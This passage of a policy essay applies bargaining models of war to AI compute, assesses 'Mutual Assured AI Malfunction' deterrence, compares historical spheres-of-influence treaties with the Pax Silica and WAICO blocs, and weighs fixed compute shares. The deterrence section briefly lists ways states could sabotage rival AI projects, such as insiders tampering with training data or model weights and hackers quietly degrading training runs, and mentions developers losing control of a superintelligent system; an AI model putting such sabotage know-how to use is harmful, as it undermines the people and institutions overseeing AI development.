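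If a state's odds of winning a war change smoothly with its share of the good being divided, its rival repeatedly demands slices too small to be worth fighting over. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Suppose war would harm the conceding state as much as losing the use of all the territory for one period, and that it values each period 10% less than the one before. It then gives up 1% of the territory every period until it has none left. If territory had no effect on power, the same state would concede 10% at once and face no further demands. A state therefore resists harder when the good creates power, but it can still lose everything through a series of small concessions.

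How much territory one side ends up taking from the other depends on how much a small gain changes the odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal. If it changes them little, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly even division. If it changes them a lot, the side that starts out ahead ends up with nearly everything.

War becomes possible when a small transfer sharply changes the odds of victory, as when it gets one army across a river. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in the odds can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. If war destroys a lasting fraction of what the states are dividing, only a fairly large jump can cause one. Distrust can have a similar effect. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny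 islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

Compute creates power at least as directly as territory does. Chips run both the experiments that lead to better models and the finished models, whose earnings buy more chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

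Compute should be easier to bargain over than land in two respects. Governments can divide it very finely, and a shipment of a thousand chips has far less strategic value than a mountain pass. A supplier can also deliver the other side's share year by year and stop if that side cheats.

However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better algorithms help most at large scale, extra compute may be worth more to the side that already has more of it. That resembles Fearon's case in which the larger state ends up with nearly everything. AI systems may also be able to take over AI research once a state has enough compute. A delivery that carried a state past that threshold would be like handing it the far bank of the river. Nobody knows where such a threshold would lie, so it is hard to write a treaty that keeps states safely below it.

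### Fast shifts, hidden shifts and disputed ones

Automated AI research is the main reason to expect a sudden shift in power. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running day and night, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and an eight-month lead would be worth almost seven years of progress at the old pace. A shift that fast would leave little time for the gradual concessions that keep the peace in Fearon's 1996 model.

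The shift could also be hidden. A rival can photograph a data centre but can't see which algorithms run inside. Suppose that B in the two-period example knows A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.8. B thinks the two are equally likely and will learn which is right only when the rise happens. Its average estimate is 0.65, more than twice 0.3, so it attacks. Half the time, A's chance would have risen only to 0.5, and the two could have kept to a division without war. A can't prevent this by saying that its program is modest, because it would say the same if the program were not.

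Governments may also disagree about what a lead is worth. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that lets a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence from a "strategic monopoly," which would also neutralize their nuclear weapons. A monopoly would require something like a way to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or an effective missile defence. If AI can't provide such a capability, a country with a secure nuclear arsenal can still refuse terms that threaten its survival, which limits how high p2 can go.

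Governments may disagree about how much each side will gain from frontier AI, and no experiment can settle the question in advance. Fearon would attribute such a disagreement between equally well-informed governments to the limits of human reasoning, since fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. For AI, this disagreement may be one of the largest obstacles to a deal. A government that expects modest gains has little reason to make concessions, while a government that expects its rival to gain a monopoly has a reason to attack.

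### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack already restrains the great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

The argument is that a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten other states. If the developer loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if the developer keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, those rivals have good reason to disable the project early, and many ways to do it. Insiders can tamper with training data or model weights. Hackers can quietly degrade a training run, and because such runs are unpredictable anyway, the developer may not notice. If covert sabotage fails,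 a state can openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, then fire missiles at the data centre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground to protect against all this would take three to five times as long and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and insiders could still get at it. A state that tries for a monopoly must therefore expect to fail.

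In the two-period example, sabotage would let B hold A's later chance of winning near 0.3 without a war. If A knows this, it has little to gain by trying for 0.8. B's motive for preventive war in Fearon's model then gives A a reason to hold back. This works only if A knows what would trigger sabotage and B can see in time that A is about to do it.

The argument is probably weakest in assuming that B can detect a rival's project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a spy needs only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch most AI companies. But they also want developers to protect model weights much better against theft, and the same precautions would help keep out a rival's spies and saboteurs. As algorithms improve, the project B has to find also keeps getting smaller.

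*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it slows both sides, but finds it implausible that sabotage could stop AI for good. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. The missile threat would also be hard to believe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because carrying it out was so dangerous. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has the same weakness in a milder form.

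The nuclear record casts some doubt on the claim that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. Sabotage takes far fewer resources than war, though, and states do use it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it only delayed the program, and Iran could not respond as a superpower could.

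Cheap sabotage can also tempt rivals to strike first. Fearon shows that no peaceful division can hold if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose A would win 70% of the time by attacking first and only 30% of the time if B did. If their combined losses would be less than 40% of the value of what is in dispute, at least one side will be tempted to attack under any division. Cyberattacks are cheap and work best as a surprise. However, an attack on a data centre leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so the victim can retaliate, which reduces the advantage of striking first. That would change if the AI systems in the data centre were doing the hacking.

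Deterrence also has to go on indefinitely. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state may attack even though deterrence is working, if one attempt to remove the threat seems less of a burden than guarding against it forever. Under MAIM, each power would have to keep watching for projects that become easier to hide every year.

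Hendrycks and colleagues see it as an advantage that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. But they also want rivals to make clear how they would respond to particular acts, and to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They want rivals to allow inspections too, so that inspectors can distinguish a bid for dominance from a site that only serves customers. These measures would make up much of an arms control agreement. Ferguson explicitly argues for such an agreement, though in June 2026 he saw little sign of one.

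Sabotage and treaties may each depend on the other. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because states would break it without a threat of force. A division of compute has the same problem, and the threat of sabotage could serve as the punishment for breaking it. This would work only if inspectors could discover cheating before the cheater benefited from it, and with automated research they might have just a few months.

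## Spheres of influence and the two AI blocs

Inspectors are essential to a limit on training runs but matter much less to a deal on spheres of influence, because it is fairly easy to see when a rival starts building railways, army bases or data centres in a country it had promised to leave alone. Great powers have made many such deals, and four of them, made between 1494 and 1944, are useful to compare because their results differed.

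### Four historical settlements

Castile and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. They drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Castile could claim new lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. But they did not specify which island to measure from or how long a league was, and navigators had no accurate way to find their longitude at sea until the eighteenth century. The two crowns planned a joint expedition to fix the line, but it never sailed. Mapmakers later put the line in places several hundred kilometres apart.

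This mattered most on the far side of the globe, where nobody knew which half contained the Moluccas, or Spice Islands. After Magellan's ships reached them in 1521 by sailing west, both crowns claimed them, and a conference of experts in 1524 failed to settle the dispute. In 1529 Charles V, who was short of money for his wars, sold Castile's claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, although the islands were in fact on Portugal's side. France, England and the Dutch ignored the line, which they had never agreed to, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far west of it. In 1750 Spain and Portugal replaced the line with a border that mostly followed the territory each already held.

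The Berlin Act of 1885 set conditions for new territorial claims on the African coast instead of drawing a dividing line. Fourteen states signed it, and no African ruler took part in the talks. A power that took new land on the coast had to notify the other signatories and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and trade. Lawyers call the second condition effective occupation. European governments divided the continent after the conference, not at it, in a long series of separate deals.

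Claims based on effective occupation were easier to check than claims based on a meridian, but the rule gave every government a reason to occupy land before its rivals did. In 1890 Britain forced Portugal to withdraw from land between Angola and Mozambique that the Portuguese had claimed but barely occupied. Eight years later French and British troops faced each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, until France backed down. By 1914 European states ruled about nine-tenths of Africa.

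In their convention of 1907, Britain and Russia divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north that included Tehran, a British zone in the southeast that covered the approach to India, and a neutral buffer between them. Each promised not to seek concessions for railways, banks or telegraphs in the other's zone, while both could compete in the buffer. They also promised to respect Persia's independence, but they had not consulted its government, which learned of the terms afterwards and refused to recognise them.

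The buffer did not last. A British company struck oil in the neutral belt in 1908, which made the belt much more valuable. In 1911 Persia hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reform its finances. Russia sent troops and demanded his dismissal, and Britain went along. The Persian government dismissed Shuster and shut down parliament. In 1915 Russia let Britain take the neutral belt as part of a wartime bargain over Constantinople.

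The last and crudest of the four came in Moscow on 9 October 1944, when Churchill listed Balkan countries on a sheet of paper with each side's percentage of influence in them, and Stalin ticked it. Their foreign ministers, Eden and Molotov, then bargained over the figures for two days.

| Country | Soviet share in Churchill's note | Soviet share after the ministers bargained |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 90% |
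| Bulgaria | 75% | 80% |
| Hungary | 50% | 80% |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% |
| Greece | 10% | 10% |

Nobody defined what an 80% share of influence in a country meant. Still, the deal more or less worked for Greece and Romania, at the two ends of the list. Stalin stayed out when British troops fought Greek communists in Athens that December, and Churchill protested little when Moscow imposed a communist-led government on Romania a few months later. The deal did not work for the countries in the middle. Hungary, which the Red Army occupied, ended up entirely under Soviet control. In Yugoslavia, Tito had won power largely with his own forces, and after he fell out with Stalin in 1948, he took Western aid and belonged to neither side.

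### What a sphere needs

A sphere of influence needs a boundary that both powers recognise. Castile and Portugal had one only on paper. The zones in Persia were clear enough that Britain and Russia could tell whose railway was in whose zone. The percentages agreed for the Balkans could not serve as a boundary, so the positions of the armies did.

Spheres of influence also face the commitment problem, because both powers have to hold back even when they could gain by crossing the line between their spheres. Stalin gave up the Greek communists and Churchill gave up the Romanians because each cared more about something elsewhere. Britain and Russia held back in Persia partly because Germany worried them both.

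Finally, a power must control the states inside its sphere to deliver what it promised. Russia could remove Persia's treasurer because it could march on Tehran, but Stalin failed to remove Tito in Yugoslavia.

A sphere of influence over AI would be difficult to establish on all three counts. The boundary is the hardest to imagine, because a country's ministry may run a Chinese model on American chips in a data centre that a Gulf company owns. A percentage split between the two blocs might describe that country's position better than a line on a map, but nobody could enforce the split.

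### Washington's tiers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that drew something like a map of spheres of influence, sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost without limit. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Roughly 120 others were each capped at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

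AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a guest commentary, treats this rule as a clear case of using AI to build a sphere of influence. Under this strategy, a great power sells chips and models more for the conditions it can attach than for the revenue. Customers get access, the seller gets their resources or factories, and its rival loses a market.

The tiers offended countries placed in the middle one, which included the NATO members Poland and Portugal as well as India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because it downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. This suggests that a sphere of influence defined by one power alone can fail even before a rival objects.

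### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

In its next attempt, Washington invited countries to join Pax Silica. The State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 with seven signatories, and it had 24 by the end of June 2026, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a newsletter. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* lists Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Argentina, Chile, Panama and Kazakhstan among the signatories by the June summit. Taiwan takes part without having signed.

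Pax Silica is about physical supply: minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. Members with scarce goods supply them in return for a share in joint investments and closer ties to American technology. Kazakhstan, for instance, has critical minerals and lies on the trade route across the Caspian. It hopes for investment, technology transfer, semiconductor and battery production, and a training programme with Stanford University.

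Pax Silica's obligations are light. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, written for Philippine businesses, describes the declaration as an expression of serious intent rather than a treaty. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed group for the job.

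Pax Silica still has local consequences for some members. The Philippine government plans a Pax Silica industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, and opponents of the plan formed a network in August 2026. One of them, Tony Oquias, told China's state-run Global Times in the interview *Development should not require Filipinos to surrender sovereignty* that he wanted independent studies of the hub's effects on water, power, farmers and the land claims of the indigenous Aeta people. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the subject, but Oquias also said that general research on data centres does not prove this one would do harm.

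The AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed around the same June summit, is looser still. The signatories "express our desire", "plan" and "aspire" in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They favour light regulation, joint research on energy and chips, wider access to compute, and joint exports of AI technology. The statement does not forbid signatories to work with China. Its membership also differs from that of Pax Silica, since Bahrain signed the statement but had not joined the coalition, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

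On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, the United States and nine partners, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement, which proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on AI security. The declaration also stresses cooperation in enforcing each member's own rules against "undue access, influence, or control".

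The nine partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The 2025 rule had put five of these in its middle tier, so the coalition's core differs from the earlier list of allies. Neither Kazakhstan nor any European Union member signed on the day, not even the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

### WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African and twelve Asian states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Iran, Viet Nam, Brunei, Georgia, Tanzania, Togo, Sudan and Dominica signed at the end of July, as China's foreign ministry announced in *Assistant Foreign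 Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that none of the founders belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is based on a treaty that governments have to ratify or accept. China ratified it first. Russia's cabinet accepted it in a decree that took effect on 26 November 2026, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). Klerk.ru also reports that the agreement itself took effect that day, but it may be confusing the agreement with the decree.

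WAICO's treaty form does not impose heavier duties on its members. Its published aims are to expand cooperation, widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. Members are supposed to share experience, align national strategies and run joint research and training. Politically, China offers what it calls digital sovereignty, each country's right to choose its own path in technology. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that Beijing set this out in a paper for a United Nations meeting a week after WAICO's founding.

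China can offer open-weight models more easily than chips, because it is short of chips itself. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to both computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Even the supply of models is uncertain, because the Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's best ones.

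| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 in December 2025, 24 by late June 2026 | 35 in June 2026 | 29 in July 2026, 38 by August |
| Form | non-binding declaration | joint statement | treaty organisation based in Shanghai |
| Members' main commitment | cooperation on supply chains and on protecting technology | shared aims, no firm duties | cooperation on research, training and governance |
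| What the leading power offers | investment, chips and technology | partnerships and wider access to compute | open-weight models, training and a say in the rules |
| What others bring | minerals, factories, chip equipment and capital | markets and support for light regulation | users, some specialists and political support |

### The letter about choosing sides

In summer 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling its partners that they could not belong to both camps. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the draft, which was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft did not name China, but it included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and ruled out combining Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

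This would have been a new condition. The Opportunity Statement has no such clause, and some of the 35 had not joined Pax Silica. The draft also treated a non-binding declaration as a commitment that rules out other commitments.

Whether Washington sent the letter is unclear. Reuters saw an undated draft but could not learn when officials would send it or whether they would change it first, and the State Department declined to comment. A commentary summarised by Caixin Global claims that Singapore had received a letter by August telling it to choose. But on 19 August Stanciuc still described Washington as drafting it. No government has publicly confirmed receiving the letter, so the claim about Singapore rests on a single summary of an opinion piece.

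There is also no public sign that Washington has carried out the threat. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for it in Washington in June and in Shanghai three weeks later. Reuters reported that this had alarmed American officials. But in November UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* still listed Kazakhstan among WAICO's members, and there has been no announcement that Pax Silica has expelled it. If it did, Washington would lose a supplier of minerals, and China's near-monopoly on some of those minerals is one of the main reasons the coalition exists.

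Singapore's position is different because it has not joined WAICO. According to the commentary in Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that membership of Pax Silica would not force it to choose between the two powers. The commentary argues that Singapore could not cut itself off from Chinese models without badly damaging its economy. Singapore still signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. It has therefore moved closer to the United States on infrastructure and sensitive technology, but it has not publicly promised to give up Chinese software.

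The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration in June, the same month that it proposed a package of laws meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. According to the Caixin commentary, these moves contradict each other, and Europe is giving away its hold over advanced lithography for almost nothing in return. That criticism is somewhat overstated, because the declaration is not binding and the Dutch government can still grant or refuse export licences. The EU will face a real choice only if Washington makes access to its chips or models conditional on what Europe buys from China.

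### When Washington cut off its own partners

The US government had already shown that it could withhold models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026, according to AI Central, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension lasted roughly 18 days.

Users lost the models as soon as the company complied, without anyone having to stop a shipment or enter a data centre. The order treated allies the same as rivals, because it distinguished only between Americans and foreigners. The equivalent under the Persian convention would have been Russia closing its banks to its own zone.

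The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June, during the suspension, and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme would be a kind of tier system for access to models.

The suspension may also have helped China. AI Central reports that before February, Chinese models handled about 11% of the tokens (units of text) that American firms processed through the service OpenRouter. That share then rose to over 30% in a typical week, with a peak of 46%. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the suspension.

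These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The comparison starts in February, four months before the order, and the Chinese models' lower prices, 60% to 90% below those of the best American ones, would have drawn customers anyway. The figures also cover American firms, whose American staff kept their access. Evidence from foreign governments and companies would be more useful, because they now know that Washington can cut them off without warning.

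### Two blocs and no bargain

Pax Silica and WAICO could become two spheres of influence, but Washington and Beijing did not agree to create them. Each government built its own group to compete with the other's, and neither has promised to stay out of any country.

The two blocs' stated goals are closer to the opposite of dividing influence. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that he wants American-led systems to be the "global default", which is a claim to the whole market. Xi Jinping says that no country should develop AI as a solo performance. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, an unlikely step for a government that wanted a recognised sphere.

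Each side also acts inside the other's supposed territory. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the pact by criticising "exclusive groupings". Meanwhile, Chinese open-weight models have many users in Pax Silica countries.

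Membership in the two blocs does not follow regional lines. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines joined the American group, Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Viet Nam joined the Chinese one, WAICO. In Latin America, Argentina and Chile are in Pax Silica and Brazil is in WAICO. Most states have joined neither.

The two groups may be asking countries for different things. AI Central notes that Pax Silica covers the physical supply chain while WAICO deals with standards, training and regulation, so a country can join both without formally contradicting itself. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that they recruit from different levels of one supply chain rather than from rival ideological camps. On this view, the overlap in membership is small because the United States mostly wants countries that make or mine something, while China mostly wants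 countries that will use AI. An anonymous source quoted by AI Central takes the small overlap to mean that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China. Both explanations fit the membership lists, and both are probably partly right.

The rivalry between the two AI blocs looks more like Africa after the Berlin Act than like the other three historical cases. A country that has installed one side's chips, cloud services and models will find it expensive to switch, so each power has a reason to supply it first. Unlike the signatories at Berlin, Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a test for which countries fall in whose sphere. Some writers suggest that one power offer to respect the other's sphere in return for restraint in building AI, but neither government has publicly made such an offer.

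### The consent of the states inside

The main objection to a recognised division is that two governments would be deciding for everyone else. Britain and Russia did not consult Persia when they divided it into spheres of influence in 1907, and Churchill did not consult Romania before offering Stalin predominance there in 1944. International law has since moved against this practice. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a third state without its consent. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states accepted that every country may decide for itself whether to join an alliance.

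An AI deal could comply with the letter of that law and still defeat its purpose. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed only on the countries where each would not sell chips, models or cloud services. Other countries would have no new duties, but each would have one possible supplier of frontier AI instead of two. It could no longer use an offer from Beijing to get better terms from Washington, or the reverse. Britain and Russia did much the same to Persia when they stopped competing for concessions. The remaining supplier could also cut the country off, as happened in June 2026, leaving it with no other supplier.

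Defenders of spheres reply that recognised limits prevent war, and that war would be much worse for small states than an unequal peace. The Cold War gives this some support. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not intervene. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled, but the two nuclear powers did not fight. They came closest to war in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, which Washington considered part of its neighbourhood.

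Hungarians would probably have objected to being placed in a sphere of influence, and such arrangements were not always stable for the great powers either. The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 eased a nearly century-long rivalry between Britain and Russia. But it also tied Russia more closely to Britain and France, which made German leaders feel surrounded, and by 1914 Germany was at war with all three.

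The reply is weaker for AI because the most dangerous competition is over AI development within the United States and China, not over third countries. Training runs and automated research inside the two countries would cause the sudden shifts of power in Fearon's and Powell's models. The two governments could divide all their foreign customers and still race at home, each with a captive market to help pay for it. A division might prevent smaller quarrels, such as one over whose companies build data centres in the Gulf, but it would do little to reduce each side's fear that the other will reach superintelligence first.

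Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is a further obstacle because Beijing claims it as its own territory. Washington could not concede the island without risking its chip supply, and Beijing could not accept a line that put it on the American side. Portugal bought out Castile's claim to the Moluccas in 1529, but nobody is likely to sell a claim to Taiwan. A deal could leave Taiwan out, as Churchill and Stalin left Poland off their list, but Poland then became the subject of one of the first disputes of the Cold War.

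### Whether states can hedge

If nobody recognises a division, a smaller state may be able to deal with both sides. AI Frontiers argues that this depends on how the great powers treat AI. If they treat it mainly as a product, a country with enough income can buy from both. If they treat it mainly as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, middle powers have to pick a patron and prove to it that they can guard chips and model weights. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its better models while China sells cheaper ones freely. A country that settles for the cheaper models could regret it if the restricted ones later matter for its security.

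By late 2026 the mixed case was the closest to reality, though not a perfect fit, since Washington was both promoting and restricting exports. How easy it is to hedge therefore depends on the layer of the technology. Hedging with models is easy as long as developers publish good open-weight ones, because a company can download a Chinese model and also subscribe to an American one.

It is harder for a country to work with both blocs on data centres. Under the November chip rule, a host country that wants advanced American chips may have to keep Chinese companies from using them, whatever organisations it belongs to. This puts more pressure on states such as the United Arab Emirates than the letter would, because they could lose access to the chips. Chinese chips are not yet a good alternative for a state that wants a large data centre, because China does not make enough for its own needs.

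States that control something scarce have more room to hedge between the blocs. Persia tried to hedge by hiring an American treasurer, but this failed because Russia had troops nearby and did not need Persia's permission for anything. Tito succeeded because he controlled his own army and the West wanted to keep him out of the Soviet camp. Kazakhstan has minerals and the Netherlands has ASML, so punishing either would also hurt the United States. Some middle-sized states could also pool their resources to build their own model, though that would take years and a lot of money.

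Poorer countries with no minerals or chip factories have much less to bargain with. For now they benefit from the competition, because both powers want users and partners. They would lose the most from an agreed division and be the least able to stop one.

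## Fixed shares of computing power

Fixed shares of compute would also cover American and Chinese data centres, which spheres of influence would not. The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set fixed ratios for the battleship tonnage of five naval powers.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. No new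 capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They chose "standard displacement", which includes the crew, ammunition and stores but not the fuel. This suited Britain and the United States, whose ships carried a lot of fuel because they had to cross oceans.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Hughes could hold firm because American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates the lowest ratio they could accept. In return for accepting 60%, Japan got a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet fights less well far from its bases, so Japan could hope to defend its home waters with a smaller fleet.

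Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the limits on them mostly held even though the treaty provided for no inspectors. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, only their size (10,000 tons) and their guns (8 inches), so the navies competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too. Japan then built the Mogami class with guns small enough for the ships to count as light cruisers, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after it left the treaties. In 1936, British dockyard workers repairing an Italian cruiser at Gibraltar found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit.

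Many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed the London treaty through against the naval staff, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot him. He died of the wound the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

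The treaty still saved its members a great deal of money for more than a decade, and the notice period gave the other members time to respond to a withdrawal. Compute grows much faster than navies did. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about sixfold during a two-year notice period.

### Cut and choose on the ocean floor

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a rule for dividing a resource whose exact value is unknown. The rule applies to minerals on the deep seabed outside any country's waters, which the International Seabed Authority administers. A company or state that wants to mine there must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and give the Authority all its data on both. Within 45 days of receiving the data, the Authority picks one part to reserve for developing countries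 or for its own mining arm, and the applicant can seek a contract for the other.

This is a version of "I cut, you choose", a way for two children to share a cake. The child who cuts has good reason to cut evenly because the other will take the better piece, so they don't have to agree on how to measure the pieces.

On the seabed, the applicant has explored the sites but the Authority hasn't. Hiding which site is richer wouldn't help the applicant, since an Authority that knew nothing would still pick the richer one half the time. The applicant gains only if it can make the poorer site look slightly better, so the rule requires it to share its data.

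States could divide new chips the same way. Suppose one state puts 100 H100s in one lot and 40 of the newer B200s in the other. By American regulators' measure, the B200s have 91% of the H100s' computing power, but they draw 40 kilowatts instead of 70. A state short of electricity would choose the B200s, and one with electricity to spare might choose the H100s. The two states don't have to agree on a fair unit of measurement.

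The method would not work for chips already installed, since nobody could let Beijing choose the data center Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An equal division also doesn't ensure that each part goes to the intended users. For example, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, gained rights to two of the reserved seabed areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored.

### An equal split of inference compute

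In April 2025 Goldstein and Salib proposed that the United States and China split inference compute roughly equally, as part of a plan for a joint laboratory. They argue that even the best model is of little use to a state that can run far fewer copies of it than its rival.

They prefer a split to disarmament because the AI systems that would help an army would also speed up science and cure diseases. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a state that gave up these AI systems would lose their civilian benefits. With an equal split, both countries keep those benefits and neither gains a decisive military advantage.

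Goldstein and Salib call the split perhaps the most ambitious part of their plan but do not explain how to carry it out. One difficulty is that the same chips can usually do both training and inference, so a state could secretly train a model on its half. AI agents also use inference to do research, and a state might gain more from running ten thousand AI researchers than from serving a hundred million chatbot users.

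It is also unclear what "equal" should mean for countries of different sizes. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so splitting compute in half would give the United States about four times as much per person. That may not matter for the military balance, but China could reasonably bring it up.

### How equal shares drift apart

Suppose states A and B each hold 100,000 H100-equivalents and neither may add more. A's engineers triple the efficiency of their software every year, and B's engineers double theirs. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by how many times more efficient the software has become since the start.

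| | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| After one year | 300,000 | 200,000 | 3 to 2 |
| After two years | 900,000 | 400,000 | 9 to 4 |
| After three years | 2,700,000 | 800,000 | 27 to 8 |

Both states have kept the treaty, but after two years A can do more than twice as much as B. To make their output equal again, A would have to give B about 38,500 of its chips. A would then have 61,500 and B 138,500, and each state could do the work of about 554,000 of the original H100-equivalents.

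A rule like that would penalize A for making its software more efficient. A would have a strong reason to hide its progress, which inspectors can't see from outside. If A shared its software instead, both sides would have 900,000, and A would lose its lead but keep all its chips.

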